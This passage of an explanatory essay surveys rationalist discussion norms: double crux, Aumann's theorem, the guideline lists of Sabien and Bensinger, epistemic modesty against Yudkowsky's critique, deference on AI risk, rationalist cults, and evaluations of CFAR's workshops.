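2. **Make it concrete.** "Work" and "much more capable" are vague, so they pick a decision. A company is about to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. Mira wants it to stop several times during training for full safety tests, while Jonas would test only at the end.
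3. **Look for cruxes.** Mira fears that a dangerous ability could appear suddenly, halfway through training. Jonas expects abilities to grow smoothly, so that the company can predict them from smaller models. Each would switch sides if the other were right about this.
4. **Imagine the answer.** Mira pictures learning that growth is smooth and asks herself whether she would really accept a single round of tests. She would, but only if the model could not hide its abilities from the testers. She had not mentioned that condition before, and Jonas accepts it.
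5. **Check, or go round again.** They look up how well successive models broke into test computers. On a break-in that takes five steps, success leapt from 8% to 59% between one model and the next. But success at each single step rose only from 60% to 90%, and since 0.6⁵ is about 8% and 0.9⁵ about 59%, this is the same improvement measured in two ways. They now have to decide which measure matters for safety.

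Mira and Jonas still disagree, but about a narrower question that they can investigate. Real conversations are less tidy than theirs. In *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*, a written exchange from the same month, Gabriel Alfour was pessimistic for three reasons: he expected a race in which AI developers cut corners, he thought alignment was hard in ways people handle badly, and he saw little time to improve. Christiano asked what the race would involve, such as too little investment in alignment or an unwillingness to slow down. Christiano predicted that alignment would receive 5% to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the danger looked. People can eventually check that prediction, but even if Alfour were wrong about the race, he could still be pessimistic for his other two reasons.

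### When double crux stalls

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that thoughtful people seldom rest a view on one consideration, and that two people rarely rest their views on the same one. Suppose someone starts at even odds and has ten independent reasons for a belief, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Together they give odds of 58 to 1, or 98.3%. If an opponent refutes one of them, the odds fall to 38 to 1, which is still 97.5%. If a single reason had supplied the whole 58 to 1, losing it would have returned the belief to 50%.

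A question can also be a crux for only one of the two people. Lewis had bet with another researcher, Carl Shulman, about the quality of MIRI's work. He expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but thought that Shulman might lose and still reasonably keep a favourable view on other grounds. Lewis preferred the way good philosophers he knew handle disagreements. They list the main considerations on each side, begin with those most likely to shift somebody's confidence, and move on when a topic stops being productive. He added that reading about the subject would often be a better use of the time.

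A CFAR instructor who had worked on the method agreed with much of this, and reported using one-sided techniques more often than double crux. But the instructor had found single cruxes to be more common than Lewis supposed, because many reasons can depend on one unstated assumption. For example, textbooks and school experiments all support the figure of 9.8 metres per second squared for the acceleration of a falling object, but a person who discovered that they were on the Moon would abandon that figure at once. In one real conversation, a dispute about open borders depended on how many more people would migrate, and the two people settled it with published statistics and a rough calculation.

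*A taxonomy of Cruxes* allows several considerations to form a crux jointly, but treats a long list as a sign that the speaker may have missed something simpler underneath. It recommends stepping back and trying a very general summary of the view as the crux. This will help if the view rests on a hidden assumption, like the one about the Moon, but not if the speaker's reasons are independent.

How often disagreements have shared cruxes is therefore an empirical question. One defender of double crux said they would value the method highly if people could find a shared crux in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and would lean towards abandoning the research if the figure were 10% to 25%. According to the handbook, nobody had formally studied the method.

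Sometimes the two people know too little about the subject. A reader of the handbook described rationalists who tried to settle whether a surgeon was cutting correctly by searching their own beliefs for a crux. None of them had studied medicine, so they needed a textbook instead.

Knowing the other side's arguments well does not guarantee progress either. One MIRI researcher, who estimated having spent 20 hours discussing AI with Karnofsky alone, concluded that trying to resolve old, entrenched disagreements was not worth the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more organised attempt, which brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The journalist Dylan Matthews observed that the participants encountered a lot of new information and contrary opinion but did not change their beliefs very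 much. The sample was small, and the participants may have been unusually committed to their views, but the result is still evidence against the hope that people who disagree about AI mostly need to listen to each other.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

Part of the inspiration for double crux was a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. It concerns two people, here called Ana and Ben, who meet three conditions:

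- They have a common prior, so they would give every claim the same probability if neither had any private information.
- Each revises that prior by Bayes' rule, and both know what the other might have observed.
- Their present probabilities for some claim are common knowledge. Each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The two probabilities must then be equal. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ana's probability is a and Ben's is b, and let M be the set of possibilities that this common knowledge leaves open. Ana's probability would be a whatever she had observed within M, since otherwise a would not be common knowledge. Her probability for the claim given only M is an average of her probabilities across those possible observations, so it is also a. By the same argument, Ben's probability given M is b. Because they share a prior, their probabilities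 given M are the same, so a = b.

Ana and Ben can reach the same estimate without describing their evidence. Suppose both start at 50% that a bridge is unsafe, and each inspects it independently. Ana's findings have a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her estimate to 80%. Ben's have a ratio of one half, which lowers his to 33%. When they exchange estimates, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, and both move to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%.

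Two people can agree even when each has evidence the other lacks. If Ana sees how one fair coin landed and Ben sees how another landed, each thinks there is a 50% chance that the coins match. They agree, but they would have to tell each other what they saw to learn whether the coins match.

Rationalists concluded from the theorem that people should be slow to "agree to disagree". Sabien treats a disagreement as a sign that two people reason differently or that one of them has information the other lacks. Davis adds that ideal reasoners could not predict how they would disagree. Once Bob has told Carol his estimate, he should not expect her new estimate to be either higher or lower than his. Ordinary arguments are more predictable, since people who explain their politics to an opponent can guess that the opponent will still disagree afterwards.

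Disagreements last because real people don't meet the theorem's conditions. Bayes' rule does not supply a common prior. Lewis suspects that careful people often agree on the public evidence but start from different mixtures of experience and intuition, which are hard to put into words. People also doubt each other's competence. If Ana thinks Ben rushed his inspection, his 33% will hardly change her estimate, and he may think the same of her. Some people are not trying to find out what is true. Davis points out that someone who benefits when others hold a belief has good reason to keep arguing for it, which is dishonest but not irrational. Many disagreements are also about values, to which the theorem does not apply.

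So a lasting disagreement shows only that at least one condition fails, which may not be the one about reasoning well. Sabien advises both sides to look for more of the truth instead of moving towards each other. If two people give a claim probabilities of 20% and 80% and settle on 50% to end the argument, they have learned nothing about whether it is true.

### Sabien's list, Bensinger's list and Davis's objection

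Early in 2023, two writers tried to set down the community's rules of discussion. Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* has ten guidelines, plus a preliminary one that good discussion takes effort. These did not match Bensinger's own idea of the basics, so he wrote *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, which also has ten main points.

| | Sabien | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Don't say plainly false things | Don't try to give anyone a less accurate picture, by whatever means |
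| Confidence | Say roughly how sure you are | Put some kind of number on your uncertainty |
| Alternatives | Keep at least two hypotheses in mind | Ask what evidence you have against the alternatives |
| Other people's words | Separate what they said from what it seems to imply, and let them try again | Separate the same things, and paraphrase to check |
| Good faith | Behave as if others are also seeking the truth | Reward good reasoning, and prefer forgiveness to punishment |
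| Mainly in one list | Take the greatest care when describing what goes on in someone else's mind | Never answer arguments with threats or violence, and remember what the conversation is for |

Sabien's guidelines mostly concern individual sentences. He would replace "keto works" with an account of what the speaker ate, for how long, and how much weight they lost. He thinks people who break a guideline should have a specific reason and be willing to discuss it, and those without the energy to meet the standard should usually say nothing. Bensinger focuses more on group habits. He describes two rival factions, each believing a false generalisation supported by many small points. Members could correct it by challenging the points one at a time, but anyone who does so looks disloyal. He therefore wants people to be free to dispute a detail without taking a position on the larger question.

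Sabien wrote his guidelines by listing a dozen people who he thought communicated unusually well, including Bensinger, and noting what they did more often than others. This is weak evidence that the guidelines lead to truth, because he picked people whose way of arguing he admired and did not compare how often they were right. Some readers also objected that the title made his preferences look like a consensus, especially since he had blocked some of his critics from commenting on his posts. One reviewer thought the post was one of the most useful of the year but could still imagine replacing almost any of the guidelines.

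In *“Rationalist Discourse” Is Like “Physicist Motors”*, Davis argues that no list of guidelines can be the basics of reasoning. Every working motor obeys the laws of physics, but electric motors and jet engines have very different designs, and engineers use physics to explain why each design works. Similarly, the basics of reasoning are principles, such as what makes an observation evidence, and people need them to judge guidelines. Courts assign each side a conclusion to defend, which is the opposite of what Sabien recommends, yet they often reach the truth because each lawyer looks for evidence that the other would rather ignore. Davis acknowledges that this system is flawed, since a lawyer who finds evidence for the other side has no incentive to report it.

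Davis can connect most of Bensinger's points to the principles of inference. The point against violence, for example, fits because violence works equally well for people who are wrong. Davis can't make that connection for goodwill, and asks why a harsher discussion would be more likely to reach a false answer. Davis also worries that rewarding people for changing their minds will make those who already tend to agree with whoever is in front of them do so even more.

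One commenter replied that people who feel attacked defend their side instead of weighing evidence, so a norm that prevents this helps accuracy. Bensinger granted that goodwill looked a little odd on the list and said he could not yet explain why it seemed so important. The commenter's explanation is plausible, but it depends on human psychology, and a group that doesn't mind bluntness might not need the norm. LessWrong's moderators have had to deal with disagreement over whether it is needed. The guidelines are still useful despite Davis's objection, because a beginner can follow one before understanding the reason for it, but will need the reason to know when to make an exception.

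### Outside the community

When Bensinger posted his list on the EA Forum, several readers said such norms worked badly with anyone who was not a rationalist. One thought that an expert on nuclear policy who heard about "inferential distances" (gaps in background knowledge between speaker and listener) would be confused or put off. Another, a mathematician, found that terms like "crux" made conversations more tiring and less clear, and thought that stating beliefs as probabilities made guesses seem more scientific than they were. One reader also complained that honesty could fail in front of a crowd, saying that creationists tended to win over audiences in debates with evolutionary scientists, despite terrible evidence, because they were better at rhetoric.

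Bensinger replied that his list recommends simple, concrete language and does not require any jargon. The complaint about vocabulary is easy to meet, since people can ask "what would change your mind?" instead of "what's your crux?". He also said that the norms were for people trying to find the truth together, not for beating a creationist in front of a lay audience. He agreed that the norms put the emphasis in the wrong place for dealing with people who argue in bad faith.

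How well assuming good faith works depends on who else is in the conversation. Sabien defends the assumption with a bag of marbles, 70% black and 30% white. Someone who always guesses black is wrong 30% of the time, while someone who guesses white at random three times in ten is wrong 42% of the time. Likewise, if most people are sincere, treating everyone as sincere leads to the fewest mistakes, unless there is clear evidence against a particular person. But some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose trusting a dishonest person does five times as much harm as distrusting an honest one. If 70% of people are sincere, always trusting does 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 units of harm per person, and always distrusting does only 0.7. On a forum where 95% are sincere, always trusting does 0.25 units and always distrusting does 0.95.

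Sabien had allowed for this in a pledge he circulated some years before his *Basics*. The pledge's 17 public signatories, including Bensinger and Demski, promised among other things not to overstate their claims or quietly leave a debate they were losing. The pledge did not bind them where nobody else followed such norms and doing so would seriously disadvantage them for no real benefit.

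## When to defer to experts and when to trust one's own judgement

Nobody has time to work through every question, so people take much of what they believe from others. A newcomer to alignment may find one researcher who thinks AI is 99% likely to kill everyone and another who says 5%, and be unable to evaluate either one's reasons. Rationalists disagree about how much someone in that position should rely on experts, and about who the experts are.

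### Inside and outside views

Taking the inside view means judging a case by a model of its details, while taking the outside view means asking how similar cases have turned out. The outside view guards against wishful planning, but the answer depends on which cases count as similar.

Take the question on which Christiano and Yudkowsky bet in early 2022, whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in any of the next four years. For an inside view, a forecaster would study the best existing systems and estimate how fast they were improving. For an outside view, the forecaster could note that the contest had taken place 62 times without an AI winning gold. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts after n failures as

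k / (n + k + 1).

With 62 failures and four attempts to come, the rule gives a probability of 4/67, or 6%. But for most of those 62 contests, nobody was trying to build an AI that could win. If only the last two contests count, the same rule gives 4/7, or 57%. The history of chess would again suggest a low figure, since about 40 years passed between the first chess programs and a program's victory over a world champion.

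An AI did win gold, but one result can't show that two contests were the right number to count. To count only those two in 2022, a forecaster needed a reason to ignore the earlier contests, and that reason would have come from knowing something about AI research. Choosing a reference class for the outside view therefore requires some knowledge of the subject.

### Argument and authority

In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener should trust the geologist much more. But if both then present full technical cases, equally good and with references that check out, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears. An expert's opinion is evidence because true claims tend to have good arguments behind them and experts tend to respond to good arguments. Once a listener has the whole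 argument, the opinion adds almost nothing:

P(true | argument, expert's opinion) = P(true | argument).

Statisticians say the argument "screens off" the opinion. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%, but anyone who knows the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, whether or not it is night.

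The equation fails when the listener cannot check the argument. Suppose half the arguments of some kind contain a flaw, and a layperson notices 50% of flaws while an expert notices 95%. Neither rejects sound arguments, and they miss flaws independently. If the layperson finds no flaw, the argument is 67% likely to be sound, and the expert's approval raises that to 98%. A listener who could notice 99% of flaws would already be 99% sure of an argument in which they found none, so the expert's approval would hardly matter.

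Yudkowsky states this condition himself and adds that good authorities are more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out. Robin Hanson objected that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people usually give authority too much credit when they can partly evaluate an argument. He made an exception for global warming, which involves so many observations that an amateur would do better to choose an authority than to check them all. A commenter in 2024 thought people now usually give authority too little credit, because popular cranks often explain themselves better than experts do and their audiences wrongly believe they can follow the technical details.

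### The case for modesty

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should nearly always believe what an idealised consensus of experts would believe, however convincing they find another view. They should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one epistemic peer, meaning someone equally reliable.

His example is Adam and Beatrice, two peers who have shared all their reasons and still disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. An outsider who knew only that they were equally reliable would say 60%, and Adam has no more reason than the outsider to favour his own figure. If he moves back towards 80% because the shape of the leaves convinces him, he counts that evidence twice, since he already used it to reach 80%.

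The Brier score, where lower is better, supports Lewis. If the tree is an oak, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16, while the two original forecasts average 0.20. If it is not an oak, the figures are 0.36 and 0.40. Splitting the difference therefore beats picking one of the two forecasts at random, on average, whether or not the tree is an oak.

Averaging peers' estimates works less well if they have separate evidence. Suppose both start at 50% and each then sees something different that raises their estimate to 70%. The average is still 70%, but combining the evidence with Bayes' rule gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%. Averaging also doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares, though it does reduce independent errors. If 100 people guess the number of sweets in a jar independently, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's, apart from any shared mistake.

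Lewis recommends deferring almost completely to people who know far more, as the owner of a sundial should defer to an atomic clock. In a poll he cites of 38 leading American economists, opinion was fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce low-paid workers' employment. An economics student may have learned a simple argument that it must harm these workers, but the economists know that argument too, so they probably also know something the student does not. Even when experts are shown to be biased, a critic is justified in ignoring them only if the critic is more reliable than they are. Amateurs can share the experts' biases without having their knowledge.

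If everyone deferred to experts, nobody would discover the experts' mistakes. Lewis therefore suggests keeping two estimates: what the evidence seems to show "by my lights", and a belief "all things considered" that takes account of other people's views. A researcher can then spend years on an unpopular theory while thinking it is probably wrong. The first estimate is also the better one to share. Suppose Adam's estimate is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%, but she announces 60% after listening to him. A third person whose own estimate is 40% will average 80%, 60% and 40% and get 60%. The three original estimates average 53%, so Adam has influenced the result more than he should.

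### Yudkowsky's case against it

Yudkowsky attacked modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). In its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he considers when people should think they may be able to do something unusually well. His answer depends largely on incentives. Anyone who knows a share is underpriced can profit by buying it, which raises the price, so an amateur should not expect to beat the stock market. But someone who knows a central bank is making a mistake cannot profit by correcting its policy. Yudkowsky concluded from reading economics bloggers that the Bank of Japan was making errors costing trillions of dollars. After the bank's leadership changed and it adopted the policy he favoured, Japan's economy grew by 2.3%, which he took as support for his view.

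Growth has many causes, so that figure is weak evidence. Yudkowsky was also siding with some economists against others, which partly means choosing experts well. Lewis grants that institutions have bad incentives but doubts that outsiders therefore do better. Even a drug company that cares only about sales finds it easier to produce favourable evidence for a drug that works. *Book review* (2017) similarly says that people who claim to spot such failures should have decent evidence that they are above average.

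Yudkowsky also argues that modest people ignore information about themselves. People are asleep for about a third of their lives, and many dreamers think they are awake. Someone who considered only their belief that they were awake would have to conclude that they might well be dreaming. A person who is awake has better evidence than that, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of someone who has studied biases and practised calibration. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because good judgement is harder to recognise than being awake. Lewis can also accept evidence of skill, since he gives more weight to more reliable people. They disagree about whether training in rationality is such evidence before anyone has measured its results.

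Yudkowsky defers to particular people. He once spent about two months writing a script for a lesson on sunk costs (money or effort already spent, which should not affect later decisions). His colleague Anna Salamon had wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed, and he became more reluctant to disagree with her. He notes that following reputations would not have helped, because an outsider would have considered him the more accomplished teacher.

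Yudkowsky also objects that modest people still use their own judgement to decide whom to trust. Most people believe in God, and he asks why a modest atheist may ignore them. Lewis, who puts the probability of God's existence at about 10%, discounts the majority because most believers did not reach their belief independently, and he gives weight to the atheism common among well-informed people. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but he suspects that believers are more likely to choose the subject. Lewis admits that deciding whom to discount comes close to judging the question itself. The answer can also depend on which experts are asked. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while the physicists working on one would have said it was. For AI, one could defer to AI experts or to superforecasters. Their median estimates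 of extinction risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament differed by a factor of about eight, so a person who defers to experts must still choose between the two groups.

Modesty also seems to count against itself, because few philosophers accept a version as strong as Lewis's. He responds by exempting beliefs about modesty, an exception he calls inelegant.

Yudkowsky says he has not seen modest people get better results. Median forecasts in tournaments are accurate, which suggests that modesty would help, but some people reliably forecast better than others, so giving everyone equal weight wastes information. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a review of the book, agrees with its advice to judge institutions case by case but finds it fairly obvious. The reviewer had never encountered the extreme modesty the book attacks, though Lewis's essay, *In defence of epistemic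 modesty*, shows that at least one person held something close to it. According to a commenter on that essay, much of the practical difference is that Lewis thinks committed effective altruists are too confident in their own arguments, while Yudkowsky thinks they are not confident enough.

### Deference to Yudkowsky on AI risk

Newcomers to alignment often hear that they should form their own views. This takes a long time, so many rely on a few prominent people in the meantime. Their posts are easy to find on forums where established users' votes count for more. These prominent people may also have influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

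In a 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky treated human extinction from AI as almost certain. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, thought the essay frightened people mainly because of who had written it, since it contained few new arguments. He replied in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should read Yudkowsky's arguments but not defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel acknowledged that Yudkowsky does not ask for deference and has often warned against it.

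Garfinkel bases his case on Yudkowsky's record, including two predictions that failed. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligent AI came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Garfinkel's other examples are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky expected a small team with a few deep insights and little computing power to create an AI that would rapidly improve itself and transform the world. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, which fits later progress better, although he also praised Cyc, a project Garfinkel considers a dead end. By the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, though Garfinkel thinks the arguments still had large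 gaps at the time. Yudkowsky later relied on theorems about consistent preferences, which some critics say imply little about how real AI systems will behave. Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky has not publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion about how much to defer, and that he might drop the example about preferences. He stood by the nanotechnology example because Yudkowsky had devoted years of work to that belief and it closely resembled his current one. A list of failures can show that someone makes a certain kind of mistake, but estimating how often they make it requires counting their successes too. One success came later, when Yudkowsky won the Olympiad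 bet.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo replied that people who pioneer new ideas will always have mixed records, while cautious people look reliable partly because they make few large claims. Ngo considered Yudkowsky one of the best thinkers on the subject and would use Yudkowsky's record mainly to decide which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel answered that the first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may have been early because they were overconfident.

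Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but wanted to correct for this and still give his general outlook substantial weight. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a project and everyone else says 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45% and give it 30% of the weight, which raises the overall estimate from 10% to about 20%. That doubles the project's expected value, but Ngo thought a factor of two would rarely decide whether to fund something in so uncertain a field.

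Rohin Shah objected that the numbers can matter enormously. Preventing a pandemic that would otherwise end humanity makes a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but in more than half of cases if the danger from AI is below 50%. This is a strong reason not to adopt Yudkowsky's figure outright, but a weaker objection to Ngo's approach. Someone who gave a 30% weight to Yudkowsky's 99.99% and a 70% weight to an estimate of 10% would put the danger at 37%. Preventing the pandemic would then matter in 63% of cases, compared with 90% if they ignored Yudkowsky's estimate.

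### Cult-like groups

People who distrust ordinary experts may come to depend on somebody less reliable. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (Asterisk magazine, August 2025), Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the rationalist community that developed very strange beliefs. The best known is the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists linked to six violent deaths. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people associated with such groups, some of them friends or former partners. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two groups, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

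Many academics who study abusive groups treat beliefs as secondary to threats, lack of sleep and isolation. Most of Brennan's interviewees disagreed, and so does Brennan, who names beliefs as the main cause and says isolation made matters worse.

| Group | Beliefs | Isolation and living arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Zizians | A version of decision theory in which one should always escalate when threatened | Members cut themselves off from former friends |
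| Leverage Research, a research organisation | A theory of psychology, and later a belief in "demons" that pass between minds | Researchers lived, worked and dated within the group, and teams kept their research secret from each other |
| Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival | Its leader taught that people always act from hidden selfish motives | When a member objected to his behaviour, he sent whichever follower agreed with him to talk to them |

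Brennan connects the beliefs to two rationalist norms. "Taking ideas seriously" means working out what a belief implies and acting on it, and "agency" means pursuing one's goals even in unusual ways or by breaking rules. Together, these norms make a mistaken theory more dangerous, especially when people follow a leader's reasoning because they cannot check it themselves. If someone also judges actions only by their consequences and thinks humanity's survival is at stake, they can justify almost any harm. Brennan also blames the Sequences for seeming to promise that readers could solve all their problems and join a small elite shaping the future, which attracted people in serious difficulty.

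The best evidence that beliefs can matter without isolation comes from Maximilian Snyder, who allegedly killed a witness in a case against several Zizians. Ian Leslie, who writes the newsletter The Ruffian, reports that Snyder had read the blog of Ziz Lasota, the group's namesake, though he had never met her. But one case does not establish the cause, and Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative because the group has no former members to interview.

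Isolation harmed members of these groups by cutting them off from people who might have disagreed. Someone who hears a strange claim from four housemates and from nobody outside can easily think that everyone accepts it. At Leverage, people who doubted the group's ideas also risked losing their home, job, friends and therapist. Many members of such groups were poor or mentally ill and had nowhere else to go in the expensive San Francisco Bay Area.

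Shared housing and rationalist norms are not enough to produce a cult. Benton House, an early rationalist group house, was full of idealists who thought the future depended on them, but its residents learned to drive and found programming jobs. Leverage's teams shared an organisation and a way of life, but those with practical projects, such as launching a cryptocurrency, worked better than those that spent ten hours at a time analysing each other's minds. Brennan infers that people's beliefs stay realistic when they have a goal they can visibly fail to reach. The comparison between Leverage's teams is the most informative in the essay, although healthier people may have chosen the practical teams. Brennan did not compare rationalists with other communities, and one interviewee suspected that rationalist groups fail in more interesting ways than other groups but no more often.

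Brennan recommends keeping work, housing and therapy separate, and checking a group's beliefs with someone whom nobody in the group introduced. They also advise trusting a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, particularly if it concludes that hurting somebody is acceptable. Using Lewis's two figures, a person could keep exploring an unusual theory but refuse to act on it when a mistake would harm others.

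## How the norms are taught and whether the teaching works

Most rationalists first came across the community's norms in writing. Some later practised them at meetups, in calibration games or at workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Psychologists have tested similar ways of teaching people to reason better, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reviews the results. Telling people about a bias is the easiest method but the least effective. Teaching them a procedure for checking their judgement works better, and lasting improvement probably also takes practice and feedback.

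### Essays, a novel, meetups and games

The Sequences mostly describe errors in reasoning, though some essays teach procedures, such as replacing a disputed word with a description. A reader who agrees with every essay can't easily tell whether their own reasoning has changed. Reading groups help a little, because members have to explain an essay to people who may have understood it differently. One group was still meeting in Berkeley in January 2026, 19 years after Yudkowsky began the essays.

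*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* shows characters using the ideas. In an early chapter, Harry tells Hermione that 2, 4, 6 fits a rule he has in mind, and lets her test other triples before she guesses the rule. She tries several that go up in twos, finds that they all fit, and announces the wrong rule. The right one is any three numbers in ascending order, which she could have discovered by testing a triple she expected to fail. Readers can get some feedback by making their own guess before they read the answer. Near the end of the story, Yudkowsky gave readers 60 hours to work out how Harry could escape from his enemies, and threatened a shorter and sadder ending if nobody managed it. But he had planted the clues himself, and real problems rarely contain all the information needed to solve them.

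At local meetups people can try the norms on someone who disagrees with them, though what they learn depends on who turns up. Calibration games give the most direct feedback. A player answers trivia questions, says how sure they are of each answer, and sees how often their "80%" answers were right. But someone who becomes calibrated on trivia could remain overconfident about other subjects, such as AI. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) cites weather forecasters who are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge.

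### Two techniques from CFAR's workshops

A CFAR workshop lasts four and a half days. About 25 participants stay in a large house, take classes and apply each technique to problems of their own. One of the classes, Inner Simulator, teaches people to consult their gut sense of what will happen next. They can use it to imagine that a plan has failed and ask why, which psychologists call a premortem. CFAR calls its version Murphyjitsu, after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. Suppose a researcher wants to draft a paper in six weeks:

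1. She states the plan, which is to write for an hour every morning.
2. She imagines that the six weeks are over and there is no draft, and notices how surprised she feels. She isn't surprised at all.
3. She asks what most likely went wrong, and pictures herself opening her email first and never getting to the paper.
4. She changes the plan to prevent this, by promising to send a colleague each day's pages before she reads any email.
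5. She imagines failure again. This time she thinks of the week when she will be travelling, and moves the deadline. She stops when another failure would really surprise her.

People who ask whether a plan will work tend to picture it going well. If they instead assume it has failed, they have to look for causes. This technique relies on what they already partly know, so it is less useful for kinds of projects they have never tried.

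The second technique is the trigger-action plan, or TAP, which has the form "when X happens, I will do Y". The researcher first picks a small action, such as opening the draft. She then needs a trigger that is certain to occur and easy to notice. "In the morning" is too vague, but "when I put my coffee on the desk" will do. She rehearses by imagining the cup, the desk and the file opening several times. If she keeps missing the trigger, she chooses another. With the plan in place, she no longer has to decide each morning whether to start. Psychologists study such plans under the name "implementation intentions". In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR researcher Dan Keys cites a finding that the plans are less helpful to people who feel pressed to meet others' extreme expectations.

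### Yudkowsky's three levels of proof

In 2009, before CFAR existed, Yudkowsky asked how anybody could tell whether such training worked. Yudkowsky and Ravid, in *Rationality Verification*, a page of LessWrong's wiki, call this possibly the largest single problem for people who want to teach rationality. His essay *Three Levels of Rationality Verification* sorts tests by what they are good enough for:

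- A reputational test is a realistic contest, such as a martial arts master's fights against masters of other schools. If the master usually wins, the school is teaching something real, but nobody can tell which of its lessons made the difference.
- An experimental test is a measurement that researchers can repeat on, say, 100 students taught by one method and 100 taught by another, assigned at random. It can be inaccurate for each student, because the errors largely cancel out in the averages.
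- An organisational test is reliable enough to judge one person, even one who is trying to cheat. Asking people how happy they are from 1 to 10 works in research, but if a hedge fund hired the happiest applicants, they would all say 10.

An experiment needs many participants to detect a small effect. Suppose a course raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 58th. A simple comparison would need about 400 people with the training and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this. CFAR's longer programmes have had only about 1,900 guests in total.

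### CFAR's survey of its participants

CFAR's largest published study compares participants' survey answers before and after a workshop. Between February 2014 and April 2015, 196 people filled in the survey about a week before a workshop, and 135 of them answered again roughly a year later. Keys reported the changes in units of standard deviation.

| Outcome | Change | How CFAR measured it |
|---|---|---|
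| Planning and finishing projects | +0.45 | Self-rating |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | +0.41 | Self-rating |
| Satisfaction with work or studies | +0.36 | Self-rating |
| Conscientiousness | +0.24 | Self-rating |
| Happiness | +0.19 | Self-rating |
| Emotional stability | +0.13 | Self-rating |
| Income | +0.05 (not significant) | Figure given by participant |
| Hours worked | −0.10 (not significant) | Figure given by participant |
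| Logic puzzle | +0.19 (not significant) | Right or wrong answer |

Thirteen of the survey's 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount, when chance alone would produce about one. The bigger concerns are that all 13 were self-reports and that there was no control group.

In the logic puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. To avoid practice effects, CFAR gave the puzzle to half of the participants before the workshop and to the other half a year after it. Before the workshop, 34% got it right, compared with 43% after. With only about 60 people in each half, the true change could be anything from a fall of 8 percentage points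 to a rise of 26. CFAR also tested calibration and two other biases, but found no significant bias even before the workshop, so these tests could hardly show an improvement. The study therefore leaves open whether CFAR makes people less biased.

Keys examined several other explanations for the improvements. People who gained nothing may have ignored the second survey. If everyone who didn't answer had stayed exactly the same, the true effects would be 69% of the reported ones, so 0.45 would become 0.31. But Keys kept contacting the participants of two workshops until 88% had answered, and their average improvement was no smaller. Participants might also have been improving anyway, as people in their twenties sometimes do, but then those who answered after 15 months should have gained more than those who answered after six, and they had not. Keys was less able to rule out that people sign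 up at a low point and then recover. Five staff members guessed that participants tended, if anything, to arrive at a slightly high point, but none was confident.

The workshop may have changed what people thought they ought to answer, and this explanation is the hardest to exclude. The workshop taught them that planning for obstacles is good, and the question about such planning then showed one of the largest gains, 0.48. Keys advised giving less weight to that result and to the one about emotions.

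CFAR ran a randomised trial in 2012 with about 50 people. It found gains in emotional stability and in people's belief that they can solve their problems. A trial of that size can reliably detect only very large effects, of about 0.8 standard deviations, and Keys warned that measuring many outcomes made false positives more likely. The later survey found both gains again, but they were much smaller, at 0.13 and 0.16. Readers in the discussion *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* asked why CFAR's impact report for 2017 had dropped the earlier measures and whether CFAR could track them for every workshop, which would have taken little effort.

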